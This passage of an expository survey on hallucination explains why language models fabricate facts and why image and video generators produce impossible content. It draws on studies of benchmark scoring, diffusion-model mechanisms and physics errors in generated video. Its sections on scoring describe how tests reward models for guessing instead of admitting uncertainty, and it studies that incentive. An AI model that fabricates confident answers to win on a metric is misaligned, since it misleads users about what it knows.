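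Modern models have subtler limits of this kind. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as four tokens rather than eight letters, which makes its letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, listed the letters one at a time and correctly answered 1. The two models presumably had similar training data, so a lack of facts cannot be the main reason V3 failed.

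They also list other causes, including errors in the training text, questions unlike anything in the training data, and problems that no computer could solve in a reasonable time. The theorem covers many of these because it depends only on the misclassification rate, regardless of its cause. Two errors can therefore fall under the same bound and have little else in common.

### Why later training leaves fabrications in place

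Fabrication is still avoidable in a finished chatbot. A program that answered only from a database of questions and answers or a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never fabricate anything. It would be badly calibrated in the sense of δ, but users would not mind. Companies train pretrained models further partly to make them more like this program, so the question is why they have not fully succeeded.

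Kalai and colleagues blame false statements on the way models are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability c of being right, a guess earns c points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever c is above zero. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by these scores, so they select models that guess.

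Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade answers on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains factual errors or hallucinations, and a 3 or 4 for one that does not help the user solve the problem. An answer of "I don't know" could therefore still score lower than a made-up one.

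Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini does better than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead, with −4.8 points per hundred questions against −56.2 for o4-mini.

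A penalty changes when guessing pays. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns

c · 1 − (1 − c) · L

on average, which is more than zero only if c > L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

Examiners have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and abstain more when the penalty is high, as a student does on an exam with known rules. They want developers of existing, popular tests to adopt this, because separate tests for hallucination rarely get much attention.

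They tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The safeguard was simple: each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. With a penalty of 1 stated in the question, it raised the same model's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and it helped the other three models too. It also helped when the stated penalty was zero, but there the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that result does not show a benefit from abstention.

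At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and would have scored higher by never answering. They generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but far too little, so stating the rules clearly was not enough to make these models follow them well. The experiment shows only that open rubrics would reward developers for using a safeguard. That developers would then build models that fabricate less is still a prediction. Liu and colleagues also point out that an incentive to abstain does not correct a model's inaccurate representation of the world.

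### How much willingness to guess varies

If fabrication depends partly on choices made after pretraining, models with similar knowledge could differ widely in how often they guess. They do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

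The rate is therefore a share of the questions that a model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Sol at 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

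A model can have a high rate and still make few errors overall. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its 11% rate applies only to the other 42%, so it answered fewer than 5% of all questions incorrectly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

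An earlier version of the test shows how much the ranking depends on the penalty. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, against 63% and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43. Without a penalty, Astra would have led by 13 points. If each error had cost three points, Argon would have scored about 28 and Astra about 6. (Argon's drop from 15% to 4% coincided with a change of questions, so rates from the two versions are not comparable.)

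Accuracy and guessing can also change separately. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's rate on the earlier version was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. Knowledge alone can hardly account for such a drop. Carbon's rate also differed by reasoning setting, from 4% at medium to 11% at high. These figures fit the view that willingness to guess is adjustable, but they do not show what caused the differences. The companies did not run controlled experiments in which only the scoring rules changed, and the models differ in many other ways.

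### Signals of known and unknown names

To abstain at the right moment, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks a fact. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a sign using sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into many separate directions, some of them easy to interpret. They found directions that indicate whether the model recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about.

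Ferrando and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a base model, which had only been through pretraining, and found that these directions influenced whether the chat version refused to answer. They conclude that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. They also found that the directions disrupt some attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. These heads normally carry facts about a name to the point where the model produces its next token.

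A base model may fabricate an athlete's birthplace even when its internal activity marks the athlete as unknown, because training it to imitate text does little to make it abstain. Later training can teach the model to refuse when that activity occurs, but the scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues describe would weaken this link.

However, a model can recognize a person's name without having learned a particular fact about them, such as their birthday. Kalai's name is on many papers, so a model could well recognize it. A signal that tracks only whether a name is familiar would then fail to prevent the three false dates from DeepSeek-V3. It is unknown whether this happened, since nobody has reported examining the model's internal activity while it answered.

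### What carries over to images

Kalai and colleagues state that their pretraining analysis applies to density estimation (fitting a probability distribution to examples) in general. This appears to include image generators, since the proof of the bound doesn't rely on grammar, words or neural networks. But the bound could hold for images without implying anything useful about them, so each of its assumptions needs checking.

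The first condition is that the set of possible outputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image with 256 levels for each of three colours has about 10^29,592 possible versions. The same steps work for continuous values if volumes replace counts and the set of errors has a finite volume.

The set's size is a bigger problem than its finiteness. Almost every arrangement of pixels is static. If E includes them all, a random error in the Is-It-Valid test will almost certainly be static, which even a generator that often draws six fingers would classify correctly. Its err_iiv would then be close to zero, making the bound uninformative. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem in text by considering only plausible strings, and they show that the theorem still holds if nonsense counts as an error but is left out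 of the test. For hands, E would similarly have to be limited to realistic pictures with the wrong number of fingers.

Even then, |V|/|E| may be too large. A birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, but "a photograph of a hand" has an enormous number of right answers. Nobody has counted how many faulty hands there are for every correct one. If there were ten, the guaranteed error rate in the earlier example would fall from 0.187 to 0.09. If there were only two, the bound would no longer guarantee any errors.

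The theorem also requires every output to be classed as either valid or invalid, and all the training data to be valid. Kalai and colleagues don't have to specify the division because their proof works for any that meets these conditions. The division is obvious for a birthday, but if the training photographs include a few people with six fingers, six-fingered hands have to count as valid and the bound no longer covers them.

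Calibration is also less certain. The argument that δ becomes small relies on training with the penalty −log p̂(x). A model that generates images token by token can train on this penalty, and Kalai and colleagues note that tokens can represent images. The standard diffusion model minimizes a squared error instead. It still defines a distribution over images, but the argument about rescaling probabilities does not show that its δ is small. That would need a separate proof or a measurement.

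The second part of the account, on grading, does not apply to image generators in its present form. It requires answers that count as abstentions and a test that scores them no better than errors. An image generator normally returns a picture whatever the prompt, and no picture plainly means "I don't know how many fingers belong here". The nearest equivalent might be to leave out a doubtful detail, for example by showing the Glenfinnan Viaduct from below, which hides the tracks. People who rank generators may prefer pictures with more visible detail, which would reward something like guessing, but Kalai and colleagues have no evidence on this, since their tests, penalties and thresholds all concern answers to questions.

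The distinction between arbitrary facts and regularities does apply to image generation. A generator trained on few pictures of the Glenfinnan Viaduct has to fill in the track from other bridges, much as a language model fills in a stranger's birthday. But nearly every clear photograph of an open hand shows the usual number of fingers, so missing facts cannot explain why a generator gets the number wrong, and the statistical account implies that repetition should have made such errors rare. The remaining explanation is the one Kalai and colleagues give for miscounted letters, that the model represents the pattern poorly. Their theorem does not specify what an image generator represents poorly about a hand.

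## Tracing the cause of impossible images

An image generator that draws a sixth finger has failed to learn a pattern that recurs throughout its training data. Aithal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a diffusion model learns an overly smooth version of the score, the function that guides noise toward likely images, and that this lets some samples settle in the gaps between clusters of real examples. They called this mode interpolation. A second account, from 2025, holds that a diffusion model works out each part of a picture mostly from nearby pixels, so each part can look right even when the whole picture is wrong.

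### Samples between the clusters

The idea is clearest in the toy data described earlier, with clusters around 1, 2 and 3 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Just below 1.5, the midpoint between two clusters, the true score is about

−(1.5 − 1) / 0.05² = −200,

which pushes a sample hard towards 1. Just above 1.5 it is about +200, which pushes equally hard towards 2. Almost all of the change happens between 1.49 and 1.51.

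Neural networks have trouble reproducing such a jump. Aithal and colleagues plotted the learned score beside the true one and found that the learned score slopes gently where the true score jumps, most clearly in the last 20 or so of the 1,000 denoising steps. Training does little to correct this, because at low noise almost no example falls near 1.5.

As it removes noise, the model repeatedly estimates the clean value. A perfect model would estimate near 1 for a noisy number slightly below the midpoint and near 2 for one slightly above it. A blurred model's estimate rises gradually through 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 across the midpoint, so a sample still near the midpoint late in the process can finish there.

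Aithal and colleagues drew 100 million samples from the trained model, and some fell in the gaps. When they replaced the learned score with the true one and generated samples again, none fell in the gaps. This is the best evidence for their account, because the two runs differ only in the score.

The errors became rarer with more training data, in a series of runs with 25,000 to 500,000 examples, and with more denoising steps. They were also rarer between clusters that were farther apart. When the third cluster moved from 3 to 4, far fewer samples landed between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2.

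The same thing happened in two dimensions. With 25 clusters in a square grid and 100,000 training examples, stray samples appeared between the nearest neighbouring clusters. Aithal and colleagues then rotated the grid into a diamond. No stray samples appeared along the horizontal lines, where the clusters are farther apart than along the diagonals.

### Shapes and hands

Pictures are harder to interpret than numbers. In the shapes data described earlier, each kind of shape has its own column and appears at most once per picture. Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 5,000 of these pictures, and about 5% of the pictures it generated repeated a shape, such as a square near the top and another near the bottom.

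The model drew two solid squares in these pictures. Averaging the pixels of a picture with a high square and one with a low square would give two faint squares, so Aithal and colleagues looked for interpolation inside the network instead. They made a two-dimensional map of the activity in its narrowest layer. Pictures with a high square formed one region, pictures with a low square another, and the faulty pictures lay between them. This fits the interpolation account, but maps of this kind can distort distances, and the decisive test with the true score exists only for the clusters of numbers.

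There were already two other explanations for malformed hands. One is that hands are complicated, with many joints and poses. The other is that hands in ordinary photographs are often small or partly hidden, for example behind a cup. Aithal and colleagues tested the second explanation using photographs of 190 people opening and closing their fingers against a white background, so that nothing hid the fingers. The model still produced hands with the wrong number of fingers, sometimes as many as eight, so hidden fingers can't be the whole explanation.

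The link from this result to mode interpolation is an analogy. The same finger appears in different positions in different photographs, and a network that blurs the choice between two positions might draw the finger in both, just as it drew two squares. Aithal and colleagues could not check this directly, because nobody can write down the true score for photographs of hands.

### Changing how sharp the score is

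If blur causes these errors, adding blur should produce more of them and removing it fewer. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues tested both predictions in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026). They first penalized large weights in the network, which limits how steeply its output can change. On a mixture with clusters at 1, 1.5 and 2, a stronger penalty led to a smoother score and more samples between the clusters. A smaller training set had the same two effects.

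They also proved that a smooth score forces some probability to leak out of the clusters. For a point x at a distance δ from a region with plenty of real data, the model's density satisfies

p_θ(x) ≥ C_b · exp(−S·δ − (L/2)·δ²).

C_b is the lowest density that the model assigns to the edge of the region, and S is an upper bound on the size of the score. L is the score's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the score changes from place to place, so a smoother score has a smaller L. If S is 10 and δ is 0.2, the density at x is at least 0.005% of C_b when L is 400 and at least 1.8% when L is 100. The second lower bound is about 400 times the first.

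This result only sets a minimum for the leak, so it does not guarantee that a steeper score will leak less. L matters only if S describes the score at the edge of the region. If S limited the score everywhere, the higher minimum C_b · exp(−S·δ) would hold whatever L is.

The experiments are more persuasive than the formula. Bhosale and colleagues added a training penalty that grows when the score changes too slowly, and weighted it more heavily in the late denoising steps. Calculating every rate of change in an image would take too long, so they estimated the rates from the model's predicted variance for each pixel. They tested the penalty on models that generate pixels directly and on latent models, which generate a compressed code first. The table gives the percentage of faulty images.

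| Data | Pixel model | Pixel model with penalty | Latent model | Latent model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 29.5 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| Hands | 23.3 | 5.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Playing cards | 22.4 | 2.3 | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| Chess positions | 71.0 | 56.0 | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Bhosale and colleagues summarize the improvement as up to about 25%, which refers to percentage points. On shapes, the penalty removed nine errors in ten. (Their starting rate is far above the 5% that Aithal and colleagues found, partly because they also counted missing and misplaced shapes.)

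The penalty had less effect on latent models, where it removed only about one faulty hand in six. These results are more relevant to large systems, many of which work on a compressed code. Most of the pixel model's chess boards were still illegal with the penalty, whereas only 12% of the latent model's boards were illegal without it. The two models differ in several respects, but smoothness is evidently not the only thing that determines whether a board is legal.

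These results also don't prove that smoothness is the cause. In a separate comparison on hands, the penalty cut the error in the estimated score by about 30% and the share of faulty hands from 11% to 5%. A more accurate score should reduce faults whether or not smoothness caused them. Across the hand models, the error in the score accounted for less than half of the variation in faulty hands (R² = 0.44).

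Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, avoided part of this problem by leaving the trained network alone. They changed the score only while generating samples, using the rule

sharpened score = s(x) − α · s″(x),

where s″ is the second derivative and α sets the strength. To estimate s″, they compared the network's output at x with its output slightly to either side. The learned score has a dip just before the midpoint between two clusters and a peak just after it. Subtracting the second derivative deepens the dip and raises the peak, so the push out of the gap becomes stronger. Elsewhere the second derivative is close to zero and the score hardly changes. For images, they used the Laplacian, which adds up the second derivatives over all pixels, and estimated it from three random nudges to the whole picture.

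Among 100,000 samples, sharpening reduced the number that fell between clusters from 250 to 28 in one dimension and from 1,627 to 365 in two. In 1,000 pictures of shapes, it cut the share with a repeated shape from 6.0% to 2.1%, but the share of blank pictures rose from 1.3% to 5.3% and the share of good ones stayed at 92%. The stronger push from sharpening moved samples out of the gap without bringing them to a valid picture.

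Some smoothing is also necessary, because a network that learned the exact score of its training set would only reproduce the training pictures. Triaridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers guided a diffusion model to produce in-between versions of an attribute when those versions were missing from its training data. A general penalty on smoothness does not distinguish such useful blends from impossible ones.

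### Correct parts in wrong combinations

A generated road sign can have perfectly formed letters that don't spell anything. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of error in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* and found that the network removes noise from each symbol mainly by using that symbol's own pixels. The starting noise in one place is independent of the noise everywhere else, so if the network does little to connect the symbols, they remain nearly independent in the finished picture.

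Lu and colleagues measured this with the local dependency ratio. For a chosen region R of the picture, such as the area of one digit, they calculated how strongly the network's output in R responds to a small change in each input pixel. The ratio is

(sum of squared responses to pixels inside R) / (sum of squared responses to all pixels),

averaged over many noisy pictures. It is 1 if nothing outside R affects the output there. If R is a quarter of the picture and the network relies equally on every pixel, it is 0.25.

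Lu and colleagues used pictures of four handwritten digits in a square, in which the top two digits had the same sum as the bottom two, as in 2 + 9 = 7 + 4. They held back 200 of the 670 combinations that obey this rule. On the rest, they trained a transformer and a UNet, an older network design that shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it. At the end of training, about 90% of the transformer's pictures obeyed the rule, compared with 20.6% of the UNet's. Digits chosen uniformly at random would obey it about 7% of the time.

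However, the transformer had not learned to add. Fewer than 0.5% of the pictures from either network showed one of the 200 valid combinations held back from training, while random digits would have produced one about 2% of the time. The transformer's success therefore came from reproducing combinations it had been trained on.

For the top-left digit, the UNet's local dependency ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The transformer's ratio was also high at first but fell between 30,000 and 50,000 iterations, just as its accuracy rose. Because both networks have components that can connect distant parts of a picture, Lu and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from training, not from a limit in the design.

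Another experiment used rows of parentheses in which the number of each kind had to be even. Half of all possible rows satisfy this rule. A UNet trained on 5% of the valid rows of 16 soon drew clear parentheses, but only about half of its rows were valid, no better than chance. A UNet trained on half of the valid rows of eight eventually reproduced training examples, but a quarter of its output still broke the rule.

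This rule is particularly hard to learn because any 15 of the 16 parentheses determine the last one, but any 14 give no information about either of the other two. Lu and colleagues proved that this misdirects training in a simple two-layer network. When every pair of symbols is independent, the connections that grow fastest at the start are those from each symbol's input to its own output. If only those connections remain, the training signal that would create links between symbols is zero, so training cannot add them. The best the network can then do is choose each parenthesis at random, with equal odds of opening or closing.

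The UNet did learn a different rule for parentheses, proper nesting, in which each closing bracket matches an earlier opening one, so the symbols are strongly correlated. It went through a phase of producing invalid rows and then learned to produce valid ones, including rows outside its training data, while its local dependency ratio fell. This contrast is good evidence for the account, which explains both why the network fails and which rule it fails to learn.

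Real writing is somewhere between these two cases, because the letters in a word depend on each other, but less strictly than brackets do. Lu and colleagues trained one model on pictures of 1,000 common English words and another on pictures of 1,000 common Chinese characters. Both models first produced blurs, then well-formed pieces in meaningless arrangements, and finally copies of their training examples.

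### One cause or two

The toy experiments show that each mechanism can operate without the other. A number on a line has no parts, so local generation bias cannot explain a sample at 1.5. It does not explain the diamond of clusters either. A network that chose the horizontal and vertical positions separately would sometimes have combined two positions that never occur together and put samples in the middle of the empty cells, but Aithal and colleagues saw no samples there.

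By contrast, mode interpolation between pixels does not explain the invalid rows of parentheses. Any two valid rows differ in at least two places, and blending their pixels produces a smudge of both shapes in each of those places. An invalid row of 16 crisp parentheses therefore never lies on a straight line between two valid rows. The interpolation could instead take place inside the network, as Aithal and colleagues argue for shapes, but that version predicts much less, because almost any wrong combination could lie between two right ones in some internal representation.

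The two mechanisms are still related, because both are faults in how the learned score responds to changes in the picture. In mode interpolation it responds too weakly, and in local generation bias it doesn't respond to distant parts. A model with the exact score would have neither fault. In a broad sense, both occur because the network learns a simpler function than the true score. The narrower descriptions are more useful because they predict different errors. Mode interpolation predicts errors between similar examples, and local generation bias predicts them where a rule connects many parts as a group but hardly connects any two of them on their own.

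Some results could fit both explanations. The smoothness penalty uses an estimate of how each pixel responds to itself, so it doesn't directly strengthen the links between distant parts. Yet it cut the share of faulty playing cards from 22.4% to 2.3%, and a valid card must have as many symbols as its printed value requires. Sharpening may also help a network coordinate parts, or many of the faulty cards may have come from blurred choices about single symbols. Measuring the local dependency ratio before and after the penalty would help decide between these possibilities.

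Extra fingers could also come from either mechanism. The network might blur the choice between two positions of one finger, or it might draw a plausible finger in each place without keeping the total at five. The penalty improved hands in small pixel models, which favours the first explanation for those models. There is no comparable test for the second.

### From toy models to large image generators

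Large generators train on far more pictures than these toy models and must also follow a prompt. Lu and colleagues estimated the local dependency ratio in two large systems as they generated "a blackboard with formulas". In FLUX.1 it stayed between about 0.80 and 0.93. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 it fell from 0.97 to 0.45 as the picture took shape, which they could not explain. The high values are consistent with the account, but they don't show that the bias caused the garbled formulas. Nearby pixels help remove noise even in a correct picture, and the study did not compare legible boards with garbled ones.

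Lettering has since improved a lot. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes CVTG-2K, a set of 2,000 prompts that each ask for two to five separate pieces of text in one picture. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 gets about 90% of the words right on this test and scores 0.96 out of 1 on another test with longer passages, according to *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026). But if each word has an independent 90% chance of being right, a ten-word sign will be entirely correct only about 35% of the time.

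Other models still render text poorly when there is a lot of it. In *UltraText Bench* (2026), the open model Qwen-Image-2512 scored 86.5 out of 100 at the first level of difficulty and 42.9 at the third, while GPT Image 2 scored near the top of the scale at every level. *TextCanvasBench* (2026) reports that the related model Qwen-Image scored above 85 on measures of well-formed, well-styled lettering but only 41 on reproducing the complete text. This gap could come from local generation bias, but it could also come from the model leaving out half of the words.

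A similar caution applies to *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026), in which one of the better models got most characters right but often got words wrong. If 98% of characters are correct and errors are independent, about one five-letter word in ten will contain a mistake. The error rate will therefore be higher for words than for characters, even in a model with no special difficulty combining letters.

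Compression may also cause bad lettering. The HiDream model generates pixels directly, without a compressed code, and scored slightly higher than GPT Image 2 on both tests. Its developers credit this design because compression can lose fine detail. But they did not isolate its effect, and neither of the two mechanisms involves a decoder.

Figures for hands are less precise. *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026) had 23 people judge 600 pictures from Imagen, Midjourney and FLUX. The pictures that most judges found free of defects included 136 of objects and scenes but only 18 of people and hands. The defects included an artificial, computer-graphics look, so the study doesn't give a rate of wrong fingers. *ArtifactLens* (2026) compares several collections of faulty pictures. Hands are the most common problem in most of the collections, and account for about 60% of the faulty pictures in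 two of them. These shares cover only faulty pictures, so they don't measure how often a generator makes one.

Even deciding whether a body is drawn correctly is hard to automate. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, used Gemini 3 Pro to judge anatomy in generated pictures, and it agreed with people 82% of the time. They tested the older models SDXL and FLUX.1, so their work does not give an error rate for the best generators of late 2026 either.

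### Counting objects

Generating the wrong number of objects is often a different kind of error from generating the wrong number of fingers. If a user asks for 20 raccoons and gets 18, the picture does not match the prompt, but a real picture could well show 18 raccoons. Mode interpolation, which produces images outside the support of real pictures, therefore does not obviously explain the error.

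*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial systems with requests for up to 100 objects. The score is roughly 1 minus the relative error, so drawing 15 objects instead of 20 would score 0.75. The best system scored below 0.75 on requests for 1 to 25 objects of one kind, and none scored above 0.16 on requests for 76 to 100. The images date from January 2025 to July 2026, but OpenAI's are from early 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3, so these results understate what the newest systems can do.

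To explain missing objects, Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that objects compete for space. Suppose a picture has M places for an object and the generator puts each of n objects in a place at random, regardless of the others. Objects that land in the same place merge into one. The expected number of visible objects is then

M · [1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ].

With 100 places, a request for 10 objects loses an average of 0.44 objects and a request for 20 loses 1.79, so doubling the request roughly quadruples the loss.

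The collision explanation is close to local generation bias, because in both cases the generator chooses parts without coordinating them. If collisions cause miscounts, prompts that impose an orderly layout should help. Prompts asking for a grid did score higher, 0.45 on average, against 0.32 for a random arrangement. But collisions can only make objects disappear, so they cannot produce a sixth finger, and Wadhwa and colleagues do not claim that collisions are the only cause of miscounts.

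Software also miscounts objects in crowded pictures, which complicates all these results. In *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), an automatic counter matched the human count for only 55% of Qwen-Image pictures and missed 2.5 objects on average. Human counters also disagree about crowded pictures. In NumBench, their agreement was strong for up to 25 objects and weak above 75.

### What happens outside the image network

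*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 especially difficult prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. A picture passes only if it meets every hard requirement. The table gives the percentage of pictures that passed in four of the nine categories and overall. These requests are extreme, so everyday pictures fail much less often.

| System | Text | Quantity and precision | Physical consistency | World knowledge | All nine categories |
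|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 41.5 | 17.1 | 13.1 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 19.0 | 10.4 | 13.8 | 2.5 | 15.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI) | 30.4 | 13.2 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.2 | 24.3 | 25.0 | 17.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 65.4 | 40.8 | 25.6 | 27.5 | 40.5 |

The fourth row matters most for tracing the cause. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts without changing their requirements, and GPT-Image-2.5 then drew the pictures. The share that passed more than doubled, although the image model was the same. Many of its original failures must therefore have come from not working out what to draw, such as which 23 numbers add up to 131, and a sharper score would not have fixed them.

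GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to draw each picture. A program can repeat an instruction exactly 35 times, so the model does not have to learn the number 35 as a pattern of pixels. Its pictures matched the prompts more often, but Hu and colleagues found them less attractive.

It is unknown how much of the remaining error comes from the two mechanisms. Companies often do not publish how their systems work, and some generators make images token by token. The toy results predict that more data should make impossible images rarer, and generators have improved as their makers scaled them up. But the makers changed many other things at the same time, and Bhosale and colleagues still describe hallucination in natural images as an open problem.

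### Realistic pictures with false content

Neither mechanism explains the second track on the Glenfinnan Viaduct. A picture of a two-track viaduct does not fall in a gap between real pictures, and its parts fit together. A model with an exact score function for railway viaducts in general would still draw two tracks about as often as real viaducts have them.

The world-knowledge prompts in GenOlympiad test for this kind of fabrication. Some require the correct flag of a country or time difference between two countries. An image can depict a clock flawlessly but show the wrong hour. Of the four categories in the table, world knowledge was the weakest for all three image generators.

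Extending the idea of smoothing from pictures to prompts could support the case for a single cause. If a network treats "the Glenfinnan Viaduct" as nearly the same request as "a railway viaduct", it may draw the tracks of other bridges. The experiments on shapes and hands did not test this kind of blurring between prompts. Its result would also differ from that of blurring between pictures, because the sample would fall in the middle of a real cluster, but the wrong one.

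Kalai and colleagues' account of arbitrary facts fits better, since no general pattern determines how many tracks a particular bridge has. Consistent with this, the rewritten prompts raised GPT-Image-2.5's pass rate on world knowledge from 6.8% to 17.8%, presumably in part because the language model wrote out the missing facts.

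## Tracing the cause of errors in video

A video can be impossible even if every frame in it would pass as a photograph. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, express this with two equations. Each frame I_t shows a state z_t, such as the positions and speeds of the objects in the scene, and

z_{t+1} = z_t + δ · F(z_t)

I_t = R(z_t)

where F is the law of motion, δ is the time between frames and R turns a state into a picture. An image generator only has to satisfy the second equation. A video generator has to satisfy both, so a ball that is on the left in one frame and on the right in the next is an error, although either frame would be fine alone. The first equation also requires objects to persist, because nothing can drop out of the state without a cause.

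Errors can spread from early frames to later ones too. Suppose a system makes each frame from the one before, adds a new error of size e each time and multiplies the error it inherits by k. After n frames, the total error is

e · (1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1)).

After 24 frames this is about 9e if k is 0.9, 24e if k is 1, and 88e if k is 1.1.

A swinging lamp is close to the middle case. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss*, trained six video generators to show how a hanging lamp moves when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. Each model made a 12-second video in six two-second windows. After the first window, its only record of the lamp's speed was the last two seconds of its own video. A real swing in this setup takes about a minute to fade, so a wrong speed in one window affects all the later ones. Training did not prepare the models for such errors, because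 in training they always continued from correct frames.

### Kinds of error in generated videos

In *ViBe*, Rawte, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave 837 captions of ordinary photographs to ten open video generators and collected 3,782 faulty videos. Five people assigned each video to a category based on its most prominent fault.

| Category | Example | Videos | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing subject | Three men stand on a beach, and by the last frame there are two | 362 | Artifact over time |
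| Subject dysmorphia | A tennis player and his racket change shape during the swing | 755 | Artifact over time |
| Visual incongruity | A train appears from nowhere and turns sideways on the track | 1,093 | Artifact, often over time |
| Omission error | The video leaves out something the caption mentions | 1,053 | Prompt mismatch |
| Numeric variability | The caption mentions two road workers, and the video shows one | 519 | Prompt mismatch |

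By this division, about 58% of the videos contain artifacts and 42% are prompt mismatches, but these shares do not show how often each error occurs. Two of the models have 69 or 70 videos in every category, which looks more like a quota than a natural frequency. The categories also overlap. The beach video stops matching its caption once the third man is gone, and a count that changes halfway through would be both an artifact and a mismatch. None of the five categories covers fabrications, such as a second track on the Glenfinnan Viaduct, and captions of ordinary scenes give a model little chance to get a particular place wrong.

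The clips last only one or two seconds and come from generators that are now old. In *PhyRubric*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested newer generators with 245 captions, each describing an everyday event and its outcome, such as someone turning a lamp's switch and the lamp lighting up. Before seeing any video, they listed what each caption required and what would count as a physical error. A video passed if it showed all the main elements and had at most minor physical flaws. The pass rate was 44.2% for ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, 36.2% for Google's Veo 3.1 and 14.9% for the best of eight open models.

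Across all ten models, a quarter of the videos never showed the event, and about half showed it incompletely. Only 5.9% showed it fully but got the physics wrong. The most common reason for failing was therefore a mismatch with the prompt, although 41% of the videos whose physics could be assessed contained a serious physical error. In one video, a spoon stirring ketchup and mustard jumps to a new position in about a tenth of a second. In another, the lights of a toy fire engine are on before a finger reaches the button. Each frame of the fire engine video is possible on its own, but the events happen in the wrong order.

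In other tests, physics accounts for more of the errors. In *PVBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used vision programs to estimate quantities such as the position, speed and energy of objects in generated videos. Seedance 2.5 scored 92.2 out of 100 for following the prompt but only 30.0 for mechanics and conservation laws. The researchers set the thresholds for these scores by hand, so 30.0 does not mean that 30% of the videos were right. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), Sora 2 and Veo 3 scored 0.95 and 0.98 for showing the right objects, but 0.69 and 0.68 for physics. These results differ from PhyRubric's partly because PhyRubric pools strong and weak models and counts a missing event as a failure to follow the prompt. A numerical check of energy will also catch small errors that a viewer would overlook.

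### A world model with known training data

None of these tests can show why the errors occur. Sparse training data is an obvious possible cause, but companies rarely disclose what data they trained their video generators on. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, avoided this problem by building both the data and the model. They built a world model, which predicts what happens next in an environment, given an action such as pushing a joystick to the left.

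The data set, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking robots, mazes and Atari games. Each of its 65,600 recorded attempts includes the action and reward at every step. Some attempts come from expert programs, some from random actions and some from people at a keyboard. Hansen and Wang trained on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten. Because every task has a live simulator, they could compare any prediction with what would have happened.

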